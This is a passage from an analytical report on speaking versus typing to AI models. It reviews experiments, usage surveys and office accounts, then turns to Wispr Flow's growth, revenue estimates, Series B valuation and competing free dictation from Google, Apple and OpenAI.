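| Add up the even numbers | 58% | 50% | 38% |
| Find the last zero | 36% | 26% | 31% |

On the first two problems, the odds of success for unedited spoken prompts were about half those for typed ones. The researchers found no significant difference between typed and edited spoken prompts, and suggest that students who edit may do as well as those who type. The figures don't support this very strongly, because only 26 to 35 students edited a spoken prompt on each problem, too few to detect a moderate difference. Those students also had a lower success rate than the typists on every problem.

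The students also chose their own method, so those who spoke may have differed in ability or in how seriously they took the task. Whisper had no instruction to expect programming terms, and a tool with a personal dictionary or access to the screen might have handled them better. A failed first attempt had little consequence for the students. On the first problem, those who succeeded needed an average of 1.7 messages whether they typed or sent unedited speech.

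Unedited spoken prompts were 7 to 21% longer than typed ones. Crook expects a model to benefit from the extra words, but here the longer prompts didn't succeed more often. The difference in length may depend on the task. *Talk Me Through It* (2026), a paper on making charts by voice, reports that some studies find spoken requests wordier than typed ones and others find no significant difference.

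Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, simulated people's speech and typing, which removed the differences between individuals. They took written test questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects, used a language model to reword them as speech or as the output of a dictation tool, and added typing errors to other copies. They gave all the versions to five small AI models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4. The table shows changes in the models' accuracy relative to the original questions.

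| Version of the question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Casual speech | −7.4% |
| Casual speech without filler words | −7.6% |
| Speech with tightened wording (two different rewriting models) | −7.0% and −8.1% |
| Speech compressed into a short request | −24.1% |
| Typing errors from hitting a neighboring key | −5.0% |
| Typing errors from missing a space | −0.9% |

Removing "um" and "like" didn't help the models, and tightening the wording made little difference, but compressing the question made the models much less accurate. Part of the drop came from rewrites that changed the question's meaning, but accuracy still fell by 14.9% on the questions that an AI judge considered unchanged. In general, the more of the original wording a version lost, the worse the models did. Speech reduced accuracy more than typing errors did only on questions where the model had to work out an answer.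 The researchers found no difference on multiple-choice questions.

These results support Wispr's decision to skip cleanup when someone on a computer dictates into an AI app. Light cleanup would probably make little difference there, and shortening the request is risky.

The simulation has a large gap, though, because every question began as a complete written text, so the spoken version could only lose information. A real person explaining a problem aloud might add details they wouldn't have bothered to type. The models were also much weaker than the ones people now use for work. Stronger models may cope better, but letting a model reason longer before answering made up for nearly all the harm from typing errors and none of the harm from casual speech.

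Some AI models accept audio directly, which avoids transcription errors. *Do What I Say* (2026) compares spoken and written instructions to such models on nine tasks. The two forms worked about equally well when the model had to produce speech. On some other tasks, models struggled with spoken instructions that they could follow in writing. Rastrow wants systems that work from more than a transcript, but accepting audio doesn't seem to be enough to make a system good at following spoken instructions.

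### Longer answers and more ideas

People may say more when they speak than when they type, and some of what they add may be useful. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) describes interviews that an AI system conducted by voice or text. In the analysis of wording, the 214 people who spoke used about twice as many words as the 354 who typed. Typed answers had denser sentences and more complex vocabulary, and the researchers concluded that typing took more effort and led people to elaborate more deeply. After about the tenth exchange, typed answers grew shorter much faster than spoken ones, probably because people were getting tired.

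This is better evidence for voice than the one-sentence messages in Foley's experiment, because typing could become a burden in long exchanges with an AI model. Word counts are also a poor measure of success here, since the shorter typed answers contained more thought per sentence.

*Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) compares 458 spoken and 499 typed debates between students and an AI opponent. The students expressed a wider range of ideas in the spoken debates, on measures that adjust for the greater length of speech. But they chose whether to speak or type in each debate, and may have chosen to speak when they already had plenty to say.

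Riegel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Korkmaz and colleagues in which each participant tried all four combinations of spoken and written input and output. Speaking the request and reading the answer, which is the formula of voice in and visuals out, could be very efficient, but participants most liked typing the request and reading the answer because it gave them more control.

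## Usage data, surveys and accounts from offices

Most people who use AI chatbots probably still type to them, but outsiders can't tell how large that majority is. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic don't appear to publish the share of messages that people speak, and Apple and Google don't appear to publish it for their phone keyboards either. Wispr's published figures on how much its users dictate suggest that people who stay with Flow use it heavily, but exclude those who tried it and stopped.

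### How often people speak to AI models

The most direct evidence is Inflection AI's survey of 1,000 people in the United States who had used a chatbot in the previous week. *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (Kaye, 2026) describes the typical user as "typing far more than talking" but gives no percentage. Many respondents were used to talking to machines. Some 45% used Siri regularly or had done so, and 29% had used an Amazon Echo speaker that week. Kaye recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and warns that the sample probably misses professionals who work with AI all day.

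Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that about half of US adults use chatbots, including roughly a quarter who do so daily. About a third have a smart speaker.

Google comes closest to publishing a share for voice. In its *Q4 earnings call*, covering the end of 2025, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that nearly one in six queries in AI Mode, the company's conversational form of search, used voice or images. *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, May 2026) put the figure for US searches at more than one in six. Neither figure separates voice from images, so voice could account for almost none of these searches or almost all of them. Mohan adds that image searches were growing by more than 40% a month. If images were growing that fast while the combined share barely moved, voice's share may not have grown, although the two figures may not cover the same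 searches.

Microsoft's *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) states that people engage with Copilot, its AI assistant, twice as much when they use voice as when they use text. Microsoft makes the same claim about the version of Copilot it sells to businesses. This ratio is compatible with voice making up almost any share of total use. If 5% of conversations are spoken and each has twice as many exchanges as a typed one, speech accounts for about 10% of exchanges. If half the conversations are spoken, it accounts for 67%. People who choose to speak may also already be keener on Copilot.

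OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down a sample of ChatGPT messages up to September 2026 by topic, purpose, subscription, region, age and whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine. It does not break them down by voice and text.

Research on ChatGPT shows that people use voice and text to discuss different things with it. *Investigating Affective Use* compares 398,707 typed and spoken conversations, using software to look for signs of emotional engagement.

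*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that most signs of affective use were 3 to 10 times as common in speech as in text. People choose when to speak, so the difference could reflect either speaking itself or the occasions when people prefer to speak.

A randomized trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), avoids that problem by assigning people to voice or text. People who typed asked more often for step-by-step guidance and for help drafting and editing documents. Those who spoke to a chatbot with an engaging manner made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions. Participants also received daily prompts, which influenced the topics. Still, people typed more of their requests for drafting and editing, the kind of office work Wispr hopes to win.

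### What people say they prefer

Jabra, which sells headsets, worked with the London School of Economics on an experiment with 171 office and other knowledge workers aged 18 to 70. Jabra's *Beyond the keyboard* (2025) reports that 14% of them, about 24 people, preferred speaking to an AI model over typing. The margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way.

From this result Jabra predicts that voice will be a primary way of working with AI by 2028. The prediction relies on the sociologist Everett Rogers's model, in which the first 2.5% of people to take up a technology are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, and growth speeds up when the majority follows. Jabra places voice just past a 13.5% threshold. But the two early groups add up to 16%, so 14% is still short of the majority, and a preference in an experiment isn't the same as regular use. Jabra compares voice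 to smartphones and Netflix, both of which succeeded. Fortune's *Gen Alpha won’t ever have to write an email* (2025) took the forecast further in its headline.

Jabra's other results are less favorable to voice. On certain tasks, spoken prompts scored 5.5 out of 10 and typed ones 6.9. Jabra describes the lower scorers as users who preferred voice, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users. But trust in the AI was 33% higher when people spoke to it. If both results hold, people may trust an AI model more when they are getting less out of it.

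*Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) analyzed 252 interviews conducted by an AI system. Spoken answers contained 3.4 times as many words as typed ones but only 28% more themes. People rated voice and text about equally easy to use and felt about as willing to open up in either, but 55% said they would rather type, citing comfort and privacy. *AI Conversational Interviewing* likewise concludes that voice is promising for people who are comfortable with it but risky as the only option.

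### Wispr's figures on its own users

Wispr announced in August 2026 that people had written more than 60 billion words with Flow. Weekly use has grown since June 2025, when Wispr reported just over 100 million words a week. Even if people had dictated at that rate since the launch, the total by then would have been about 4 billion. The other 56 billion came in the next 60 weeks, an average of more than 900 million a week.

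The total doesn't show how many people have changed their habits. It could come from 60,000 people dictating a million words each, or from ten million people dictating 6,000 words each, which is about 40 minutes of talking per person. It also leaves out everything those people typed.

Wispr's figures for the share of writing that users do by voice address that gap. The company and its investor published three versions, and TechCrunch relayed a fourth in *As its voice dictation app takes off, Wispr secures $25M* (Mehta, 2025).

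| Date | Source | Share of characters written with Flow | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Wispr | 72% | "Users", with no period given |
| June 2025 | Menlo Ventures | Over 70%, for more than half of users | Users after six months |
| November 2025 | Kothari | Nearly three-quarters | The average person after six months |
| November 2025 | Mehta | More than 50% | The average user after three months |

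The average of 72% and the claim that more than half of users exceed 70% are different statistics, though both could be true. None of the sources explains how Flow counts the characters people type on a keyboard.

The share of characters that users dictate rises from about half after three months to three-quarters after six. Users may be forming a habit, but some of the rise could come from light users quitting. Suppose 100 people use Flow after three months and dictate half their characters on average. If the 20 lightest users, who dictate almost nothing, then quit, the average among the remaining 80 rises to about 62%, although nobody dictates more than before. If more light users quit, the average would rise further.

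Wispr's retention figures suggest that few users quit, but they cover only those who "activate" its Flow app. In June 2025 the company wrote that eight in ten of these users were still using Flow six months later, but it didn't define "activate". If 1,000 people installed the app, 300 activated it and 240 were still using it after six months, Wispr could report 80% retention even though about three-quarters of those who installed it weren't using it. Someone who dictates one message a month might also count as still using it.

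Flow's release date narrows the group further. The app came out on 30 September 2024, so only people who started in its first 12 weeks could have reached six months by late June 2025. All Global News' *As its voice dictation app takes off, Wispr secures $25M*, a rewrite of the TechCrunch report, gives 70% retention over 12 months. In November 2025, that figure could cover only people who had started in the first seven weeks. The article also reports that the number of users had grown a hundredfold in a year, which would make those early users about 1% of the total. People who try a new dictation app within weeks of its release are probably unusually keen on dictation.

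The rewrite also includes a rare report of declining use, among people without a technical background, who didn't know what the app could do beyond basic dictation. Wispr responded by changing how it introduces new users to Flow. Flow is much better than the older software that seven of eight new users gave up within six months, but a study of everyone who installs Flow would be more useful than any of Wispr's percentages.

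Menlo's estimate of the time saved is harder to believe. Matt Kraning wrote in 2025 that the average person types for five hours a day and that Wispr cuts this to three. *What 500+ Workers Say About Typing Fatigue and AI Voice Workflows*, a survey by ClickUp, a software company that promotes voice tools, found that 39% of workers typed for an hour a day or less and 36% for four hours or more. For the overall average to reach five hours, those typing four hours or more would have to average about ten.

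### Whispering in the open-plan office

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman*, reported for Fortune that Menlo, the firm that led Wispr's round, had equipped four desks with microphones and that a few of its investors, who use Flow, were "totally voice-pilled", meaning converted to voice. But Menlo told Forlini that they sometimes "feel a bit awkward" talking to their computers in an open-plan office, and called this a possible growing pain.

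*Don't Throw Out the Keyboard in the AI Revolution*, a skeptical column by Lee (2026), quotes a Wall Street Journal report by Kate Clark on quiet workplaces at Silicon Valley startups turning into "dens of din". According to Digital Today, Clark found engineers at the credit card startup Ramp wearing gaming headsets to talk to AI assistants. Edward Kim, a co-founder of the payroll and personnel software company Gusto, encourages employees to try dictation and expects future offices to resemble a sales floor.

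Office workers are developing an etiquette for dictation. The Week's *The changing sounds of the office* describes people keeping their voices low and wearing headphones to block out their neighbors' dictation, and Allwork.Space's *AI dictation tools turn offices into louder more vocal workspaces* (2026) adds that some move to a separate space for long stretches. Dictation is also a problem at home, and Landymore's *Husband Alarmed as Wife Starts Whispering Quietly to Her Computer* retells the Journal's story of a couple adjusting to it.

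These reports show that some people dictate at work and that it bothers others, but not how many people do it. Reporters went looking for offices where dictation had caught on, since an office where everyone types isn't newsworthy. Several of the people they quote also run or invest in technology startups.

Whispering may make the noise bearable. In *The future of work sounds like whispering to your computer*, Ghoshal (2026) asks New Atlas readers to picture a busy open-plan office that is almost silent, without even the sound of typing, and suggests that whispering to computers may catch on, though it seems weird now. Forlini found the idea "borderline creepy". Whispered speech is also harder for software to recognize, so people who whisper may have more mistakes to fix.

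Whispering does less to protect confidential matters. It may keep a colleague at the next desk from overhearing, but Flow still sends the recording to Wispr's servers. *How much office talk is absorbed by technology?* (Frost, 2026), a security consultant's warning, argues that phones, voice assistants and AI notetakers have turned the average office into a place that records everything. That is an exaggeration, but words dictated beside a colleague's meeting could end up in the meeting's transcript, a risk that typing avoids.

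### Talking to coding agents

Programmers appear often in these accounts because AI agents have changed what they write. A programmer who once typed code, in which every bracket matters, may now write a paragraph telling an agent what to build. The agent can usually interpret that paragraph even if the wording is clumsy. Kothari wrote in November 2025 that engineering was one of the fields where voice was spreading fastest.

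The blogger nurguteszeug finds speech most helpful in long sessions, where an agent may ask more than 70 questions. The blogger still types short commands, wouldn't dictate in a packed office, and advises people with highly sensitive material to think about the cloud processing first. The page carries a referral link to Wispr, so the blogger's praise should be read with some caution, but the link also makes the limits the blogger admits more believable.

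A programmer who signs as Helena had a much worse time. In *voice interface hater tries it for a day*, Helena describes using only speech to write emails, talk to Claude and program in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Several of the problems had nothing to do with recognizing words:

- Speech offered no way to copy a web address or point to a particular line of code.
- Claude cut in before Helena had finished thinking, while Cursor waited until Helena pressed a button.
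- Helena normally drafts the next request while the agent works on the last one, and couldn't do this by voice.
- Watching the live transcript was so distracting that Helena looked at a wall instead.

Flow would solve some of these problems because it stops recording when the user releases a key and shows the text only at the end. But the user has to keep a hand on the keyboard, and Flow can't select a line of code for someone who doesn't want to use a mouse.

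Helena's main complaint was that speaking made it hard to think through a request. Experienced programmers often work out a request by writing and repeatedly revising it, but Helena felt that spoken requests had to come out finished, and that the model then treated half-formed opinions as settled. Speech worked well in one case, when Claude interviewed Helena about the day and loose, unplanned answers were good enough. This is one skeptic's account of one day with several tools, apparently not including Flow, so practice or better software might have changed the verdict. But the difficulty of planning aloud also slowed people down in Foley's experiment.

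Even enthusiasts go back to the keyboard for precise changes. The early adopters in Allwork.Space's summary speak most of their writing and code but type occasional edits. Wispr itself says that a single wrong word in an important document makes the user stop, reach for the keyboard, fix the word and lose the thought. Still, Kothari and Garg told Garfinkle that at least a few people had written novels with Flow, though they did not say how those people revised their drafts.

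### People who have difficulty typing

Dictation can be worthwhile for someone who can't use a keyboard comfortably even if it's only slightly better than typing. Kothari told Garfinkle about a friend's father, who is blind and uses Flow to send messages. He had given up on other tools because Siri made too many mistakes to trust. Kothari and Garg have also found Flow useful for people with ADHD, dyslexia and quadriplegia, and Kothari has mentioned users with Parkinson's disease and arthritis.

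These cases are plausible, but they all come from Wispr's founders, who don't name the users or say how much their writing improved. The same condition can also affect people differently. Helena, who also has ADHD, found composing complicated requests aloud "near-impossible".

The break-even formula from the typing experiments gives a different result for people with limited hand use. Someone who types 10 words a minute because of arthritis and speaks at 150 takes 6 seconds to type a word and 0.4 seconds to say it. Even if each correction takes 30 seconds, speaking remains faster until the software gets about 19% of words wrong. For the average computer typist, who needs 6 seconds per correction, the break-even error rate is 13%. Pain matters as well as speed, and may be common. In ClickUp's survey, 72% of workers reported discomfort from typing and 37% had pain often enough to affect their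 performance.

Many blind users can touch-type but can't glance at a transcript to check it. With a screen reader, which reads text aloud, they can hear that a word is missing, but they may not notice "ate" in place of "eight" because the two sound identical. They depend on the software to avoid such mistakes, so accuracy matters more to the friend's father than to most of the people whispering in San Francisco.

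## Revenue, customer numbers and the price paid

Wispr says its revenue grew by more than 150% in each of the four quarters before the Series B, but it has not published its current revenue in dollars. The $2 billion price could therefore be anywhere from less than ten to 200 times its annual revenue. The available evidence suggests a multiple of around 20.

### Growth of 39 times or five

When revenue grows by 150% in a quarter, it ends up at 2.5 times its earlier level. Four such quarters multiply it by

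2.5^4 ≈ 39

People also use "150% growth" loosely to mean that revenue reached 150% of the previous quarter's. Public companies usually compare a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Both readings give much smaller results.

| Meaning of the claim | Quarterly revenue after a year, starting from $1 million |
|---|---|
| Each quarter is 150% above the previous one | $39.1 million |
| Each quarter is 150% of the previous one | $5.1 million |
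| Each quarter is 150% above the same quarter a year earlier | $2.5 million |

Menlo puts the growth at over 30 times in a year, according to The Next Web. That requires growth of about 150% from each quarter to the next. The figures don't match exactly, because four quarters of growth above 150% would multiply the starting figure by at least 39. Menlo may have rounded down or measured a different 12 months.

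Dictation volume also supports the larger figure, if revenue roughly follows use. Flow's users dictated about 100 million words a week in June 2025, and their total had passed 60 billion by August 2026. To reach that total at a steady growth rate, weekly dictation would have to grow about 21-fold a year, to roughly 3.4 billion words by August 2026. Fivefold annual growth would have brought the total to only about 22 billion. All these numbers come from Wispr and its lead investor, but they are consistent enough that the growth claim is probably true.

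### What Flow costs

Flow is free for up to 2,000 words a week, which is about 13 minutes of talking at 150 words a minute. People who need more words can pay for the Pro plan, and Wispr also sells plans for teams and large companies. Sacra gives a price of $12 a month, or $144 a year, and says large customers negotiate their own rates. Its profile describes the Android app, which came out in February, as a future release, so the price may be out of date.

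That is cheap for professional software. Sacra puts the price of Dragon, the dictation program that many doctors and lawyers use, at $600 to $1,200 per user. It is also cheap compared with the time dictation can save. In Foley's experiment, speaking saved 8.4 seconds on a composed sentence of about 12 words. At that rate, someone who dictates 4,000 words a week would save about 47 minutes, for less than $3. But Foley's participants got that saving with Google's free speech recognition, so Flow's subscribers are paying for whatever it adds to free dictation, mainly fewer corrections. The published tests don't measure how many minutes that saves.

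Wispr's servers process every dictation, including those from free users, and Sacra points out that the cost of processing rises with use. A subscriber who dictates all day costs more to serve than one who barely exceeds the free allowance, although both pay the same price. Wispr has not published its profit margin, so its losses may be growing along with its revenue.

### Estimating the revenue

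GetLatka's *Wispr Flow revenue, valuation & funding*, an entry in a database of private companies, estimates Wispr's revenue at about $10 million a year as of October 2025. The entry doesn't explain the estimate and isn't very reliable. In October 2026, it still listed the Series B as a May round of $260 million, the amount under negotiation at the time.

Investors usually talk about annualized revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. If Wispr's was $10 million in October 2025 and kept growing 2.5 times each quarter, it would have reached about $63 million after two quarters and about $156 million after three.

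Another starting point is the revenue reported in the press in July 2025, about $3.8 million over the previous 12 months. Sales were rising, so the last quarter must have brought in at least a quarter of the total, or $950,000. Thirty times that is $28.5 million a quarter, or $114 million a year.

Few people have a reason to subscribe unless they dictate more than 2,000 words a week, so 3.4 billion words a week could come from at most about 1.7 million subscribers. At $144 a year each, that puts a rough ceiling of $245 million on annual subscription revenue.

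Annualized revenue of around $100 million by mid-2026 therefore seems plausible, though each of these estimates depends on a number that could be wrong. The table shows what different revenues would mean.

| Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue | Subscribers needed at $144 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 200 | 69,000 |
| $50 million | 40 | 347,000 |
| $100 million | 20 | 694,000 |
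| $156 million | 13 | 1.1 million |
| $245 million | 8 | 1.7 million |

### How many customers

The published customer counts differ by a factor of more than ten, even though they all date from the week of the announcement.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse 2.0 | More than 125,000 | Businesses where people use Flow |
| Garfinkle | 100,000 | Businesses that use Flow |
| Menlo, in The Next Web | Tens of thousands | Paying businesses |
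| Wispr | More than 10,000 | Enterprises |

These counts could all be right. Suppose three of a manufacturer's 3,000 employees use Flow. Two stay within the free allowance, and the third signs up with a work email address and pays $12 a month out of pocket. The manufacturer is then a business where people use Flow. Menlo might count it as a paying business because someone there pays, and Wispr might count it as an enterprise because it is large, even though the manufacturer itself hasn't bought Flow.

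Far fewer companies have made that decision. Mehta reported in November 2025 that Wispr had signed 125 enterprise customers. The similarity to the 125,000 businesses in Pulse 2.0 is a coincidence and doesn't mean that the number of customers grew a thousandfold. Wispr has probably signed many more since, but its August announcement doesn't give the number.

We can't calculate revenue from these counts without knowing how many people pay at each business. If each of the 10,000 enterprises had one subscriber at $144 a year, Wispr would receive $1.4 million a year from them. With 50 subscribers each, it would receive $72 million.

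Wispr also says that people at almost all of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use Flow. Mehta's figure nine months earlier was 270. That is real growth, but it takes very few users to reach a company this large. If each employee of a 10,000-person company has a one in 1,000 chance of using Flow, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

### What the price implies

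The Series B investors bought 12 to 14% of Wispr at 2.9 times its November valuation of $700 million.

Revenue grew much faster than the price investors paid. Growing 2.5 times each quarter for three quarters multiplies revenue by about 15.6, so investors paid less than a fifth as much per dollar of revenue in August as in November. If they settled the price in May, when news of the negotiations came out, only two quarters had passed and they paid a little under half as much. Either way, they seem to have expected growth to slow, since otherwise they would have had reason to pay as much per dollar of revenue as before.

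Revenue and growth vary widely among other fast-growing AI companies. The figures for Higgsfield, which makes AI video tools, and ElevenLabs, which is best known for synthetic voices, come from The Next Web. Those for Plaud, which makes wearable recorders, and Abridge, which writes up doctors' conversations with patients, are estimates from Sacra's *$250M/year Granola for plumbers*. Sacra also estimated the revenue of Otter.ai, a meeting notetaker. According to Asplund's *Otter at $100M ARR*, that revenue had risen from $81 million at the end of 2024.

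| Company | Annualized revenue | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Higgsfield | $700 million, August 2026 | 35 times, from $20 million |
| ElevenLabs | About $600 million, August 2026 | Not given |
| Plaud | About $250 million, September 2025 | 83% |
| Otter.ai | $100 million, March 2025 | 56% |
| Abridge | $100 million, May 2025 | 900% |

Investors valued Abridge at 53 times its revenue. At that ratio, Wispr would need about $38 million in annual revenue to be worth $2 billion. If its revenue is nearer $100 million, investors valued Wispr at a lower multiple than Abridge, even though Wispr had grown more than 30-fold in a year and Abridge tenfold. But hospitals buy Abridge for a specialized job under long contracts, while Flow subscribers can go back to the free dictation on their phones.

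Higgsfield, which raised $400 million in the same week as Wispr, is the closest match for growth. It grew about as fast, but its growth was reported in dollars. The Next Web argues that investors are valuing Wispr by comparison with ElevenLabs, whether or not they admit it. The comparison is loose because ElevenLabs mainly sells technology that makes computers speak, which developers build into their own products.

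A dollar of revenue is worth more at some companies than at others. Plaud gets about half its revenue from selling devices, and it keeps only about 25 cents of each dollar of those sales after paying to make the devices. Wispr sells only subscriptions, which usually leave more, but how much depends on its server costs.

Otter.ai raised more than Wispr, without setting a public valuation. Dina (2026) reported in *Otter.ai raises $320M from General Catalyst for enterprise growth* that the money came from General Catalyst's Customer Value Fund. That fund normally pays for a company's sales and marketing in return for a share of the revenue this spending brings in, so it doesn't need to value the company. Otter has more than 40 million users, including teams at over 86% of the Fortune 500. Its revenue was growing by about 50% a year when Sacra last estimated it, in March 2025, so reaching most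 of the largest companies doesn't guarantee very fast growth.

### Whether the growth can last

Michael Ashley Schulman, a partner at the wealth management firm Cerity Partners, gave Reuters the main criticism of the price. According to Outlook Business, he said "the value may be there if the growth rate survives", but warned that fast quarterly growth from a small base is the easiest number in venture capital to produce for a few quarters and the hardest to keep up once a company runs out of early adopters. The Next Web leaves out the first part, which makes the remark sound more dismissive than it was.

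The current growth rate can't last long. If a company with $100 million in annualized revenue grew 39-fold again, it would have $3.9 billion a year later. Another year at that rate would bring it to more than $150 billion, nearly four times the $40 billion a year that Garg's plan gives for the whole market.

Wispr's investors can do well even if voice doesn't replace the text box. To triple their money in five years, they would need Wispr to be worth $6 billion. If buyers then pay eight times revenue for an established software company, Wispr would need annual revenue of $750 million, or about 5.2 million people paying $144 a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year if it is $100 million now, or by 137% a year if it is $10 million. Further funding rounds would dilute the investors' shares and raise these figures somewhat. The undisclosed revenue therefore matters more to the investment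 than the growth rate Wispr advertises.

Investors respond to doubts like Schulman's by saying that people chose to use Flow on their own. In a press statement printed by Pulse 2.0, Kraning wrote that individual employees had brought the app into most of the Fortune 500 while Wispr still had hardly any sales staff. Rosenthal and colleagues saw the same thing at Acrew, where several people were paying for Flow themselves before the firm considered investing. After one skeptic tried it, half the team was soon using it.

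This counts in Wispr's favor, because growth bought with advertising or discounts tends to stop when the spending does. But it doesn't answer Schulman's question about what happens after the early adopters. Partners at a venture capital firm who try new software for a living are early adopters. The little evidence about other people is less encouraging, since Wispr had seen use decline among people without a technical background by late 2025.

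Wispr is also changing how it finds customers. Acrew's partners mention a new chief revenue officer who built up sales to large companies at the software firms Watershed and Procore. Employees who already use Flow should make it easier for Wispr to sell to their employers. But persuading a company to pay for thousands of people is different from persuading one person to spend $12, so the past four quarters are little evidence of how well Wispr can do it.

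Rosenthal and colleagues add that growth protects Wispr from competitors. When someone corrects a dictation, Wispr learns what the person meant, in which app, and how the software got it wrong, and a competitor can't buy that information. More users therefore mean a better product, which attracts more users. This is plausible for individual subscribers, but Wispr turns off data sharing by default for Enterprise customers. If growth now comes mainly from large contracts, revenue could rise quickly while the number of corrections Wispr can learn from hardly changes.

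### What the price of a minority stake shows

Investors normally inspect a company's accounts before putting $280 million into it, so several firms have presumably seen the revenue figure that Wispr hasn't published. They accepted the price, which is some evidence that revenue is closer to $100 million than to $10 million.

The investors agreed on a price for about an eighth of the company, and the $2 billion valuation applies that price to all the shares. That doesn't mean anyone would pay $2 billion for the whole company. Investors who thought the price was too high stayed out, so the valuation reflects the views of the more optimistic ones.

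Venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold. Wispr has not published the terms of its Series B shares, but suppose they carry this right, rank ahead of all other shares, and amount to 14% of the company. If a buyer then paid $500 million for Wispr, a quarter of the valuation, an even split would give a 14% stake $70 million, but the Series B investors could take back their full $280 million. An ordinary share without that protection is worth less than one of theirs, so pricing all the shares alike overstates what the company is worth.

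Venture funds also expect many of their investments to fail and a few to return many times what they put in. Ignoring the years of waiting, a one in ten chance that Wispr will be worth $20 billion justifies a price of $2 billion, even if the company would otherwise be worthless. An investor could therefore have paid this price while believing that Wispr will probably not replace the text box.

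## What competitors have done

In 2026 Google, Apple and the meeting-notes company Granola each released free dictation that tidies speech much as Flow does. OpenAI also began letting paying ChatGPT users direct AI agents by voice while they work in other apps. Dictation with Flow kept growing through most of these releases, but charging for dictation alone is getting harder.

### Menlo's answer to free dictation

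According to The Next Web, Kraning thinks almost nobody uses free dictation because acting on a user's intent takes a company, not a feature. A simpler explanation is that the old dictation was bad. In *iOS 27 beta has new and improved dictation software*, a Tom's Guide reviewer says they generally avoided speech-to-text because fixing the jumbled result took so long that it "defeats the point". If poor quality kept people away, better free dictation could bring them back.

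Wispr doesn't yet do well on Kraning's own test either. Flow can edit highlighted text on command, but it mostly transcribes and tidies speech. According to Sacra, in December 2025 Wispr outlined Wispr Actions, a project that would draft replies and carry out tasks, and made it a major focus for the following year. Three months later, Garg described the work on voice actions as barely begun. Apple, Google and OpenAI have since announced or released assistants that act on spoken requests.

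Deedy Das, a principal at Menlo, makes a more modest defense in a post on X, which Carey quotes in *Wispr Raises $280M to Expand Voice AI Beyond Dictation* (2026). Das accepts that software is "easier to replicate than ever before" and says a company therefore has to win on quality, growth, retention and revenue while expanding its servers, sales force and team. Das thinks dictation is much more complex than it looks.

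BetterWispr, a free Mac app, copies much of what a Flow user sees. The user holds a shortcut, talks and gets clean text, with a different style for each kind of app and meeting notes built in. Speech recognition runs on the user's own Mac. These visible features are easy to copy, but it is much harder to make dictation fast and reliable for millions of people with different accents, languages and devices. Das is right that this difficulty will stop most small competitors, but it won't stop Apple, Google or OpenAI, which have more engineers and money than Wispr.

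### Free dictation from Google and Apple

Google released a dictation app for the iPhone, AI Edge Eloquent, in April 2026, about 18 months after Flow came out. On 12 May it announced Rambler, a similar feature for its Android keyboard, Gboard, according to Android Authority's *Gboard is learning to turn your stream-of-consciousness rambling into polished text* (2026).

Google's dictation feature Rambler, part of its Gboard keyboard, arrived on Pixel 11 phones in August. Li (2026) describes how it works in *Pixel 11’s Gboard Rambler is prompt-based, rather than real-time*. The user taps a microphone icon and talks, but no text appears until they tap a checkmark. Rambler leaves out filler words and can also change the style or expand the text on request. Google kept the older dictation as an option for people who want to see their words as they speak.

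Rambler can use the names and terms already in a person's Gboard dictionary. Android Authority's *Gboard's Rambler could learn your slang as you speak along* (2026) found that a test version had a second dictionary for words learned from voice typing, so Rambler may also learn new ones. The full version relies on Google's servers and has a usage limit, which Google hasn't specified. Google told Android Authority that people who reach the limit get the simpler offline version. The limit suggests that this kind of dictation is too expensive for even Google to want to give away unlimited amounts.

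Google has also copied Flow's main function on the Mac. Google's *Here’s how to use intelligent dictation in Gemini for macOS* (2026), posted eight days after Wispr announced its funding, describes a feature that lets people dictate into any window. The feature removes "ums", applies corrections speakers make mid-sentence and puts the finished text at the cursor.

Apple took a different approach by running its new dictation on the device itself. Apple (2026) announced it on 8 June as part of a rebuilt Siri, promising that it would capitalize, punctuate and format text as the user speaks. MacRumors' *Advanced AI Dictation Not Enabled by Default in iOS 27 Beta* (2026) explains that the model has 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only one to four billion at a time. It needs a recent device with at least 12GB of memory, which rules out even the standard iPhone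 17.

That leaves many iPhone owners without it until they buy a new phone, which gives Wispr some time. But Apple gains a lot by running the model on the phone. It has no server bill for each dictation and no need for a weekly limit. The speech also stays on the phone, whereas Flow has to send every recording to Wispr.

The new dictation came with iOS 27, which 91mobiles reported would reach the public on 14 September. The feature was off by default in the first test version. Spokenly, which makes a competing dictation app, relays forum users' reports that the final release turns it on automatically. The evidence for this is thin, but the default matters because most people never look for a setting they haven't heard of.

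In Apple's own tests, people preferred the new system to the old one overall by 44.7% to 17.6%. The rest, about 38%, presumably had no preference. The tests show that Apple improved on its old dictation, but not whether it has caught up with Flow. *Advanced Dictation is off by default in iOS 27*, a post on the blog Birchtree, found the test version clearly better than before but still behind Aqua Voice and Flow on the Mac. The blogger also plans to use dictation more often, so free dictation doesn't have to beat Flow to attract people who have never paid for it.

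### Assistants that act on spoken requests

OpenAI added ChatGPT Voice to its desktop app on 23 July 2026. A user can press a shortcut in another program, start talking, and set several agents to work while the conversation continues. In OpenAI's example, someone planning a work trip asks ChatGPT to check the calendar for conflicts, search the inbox for flight changes and prepare notes for meetings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*). ChatGPT Voice also works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so programmers can direct their agents by speaking.

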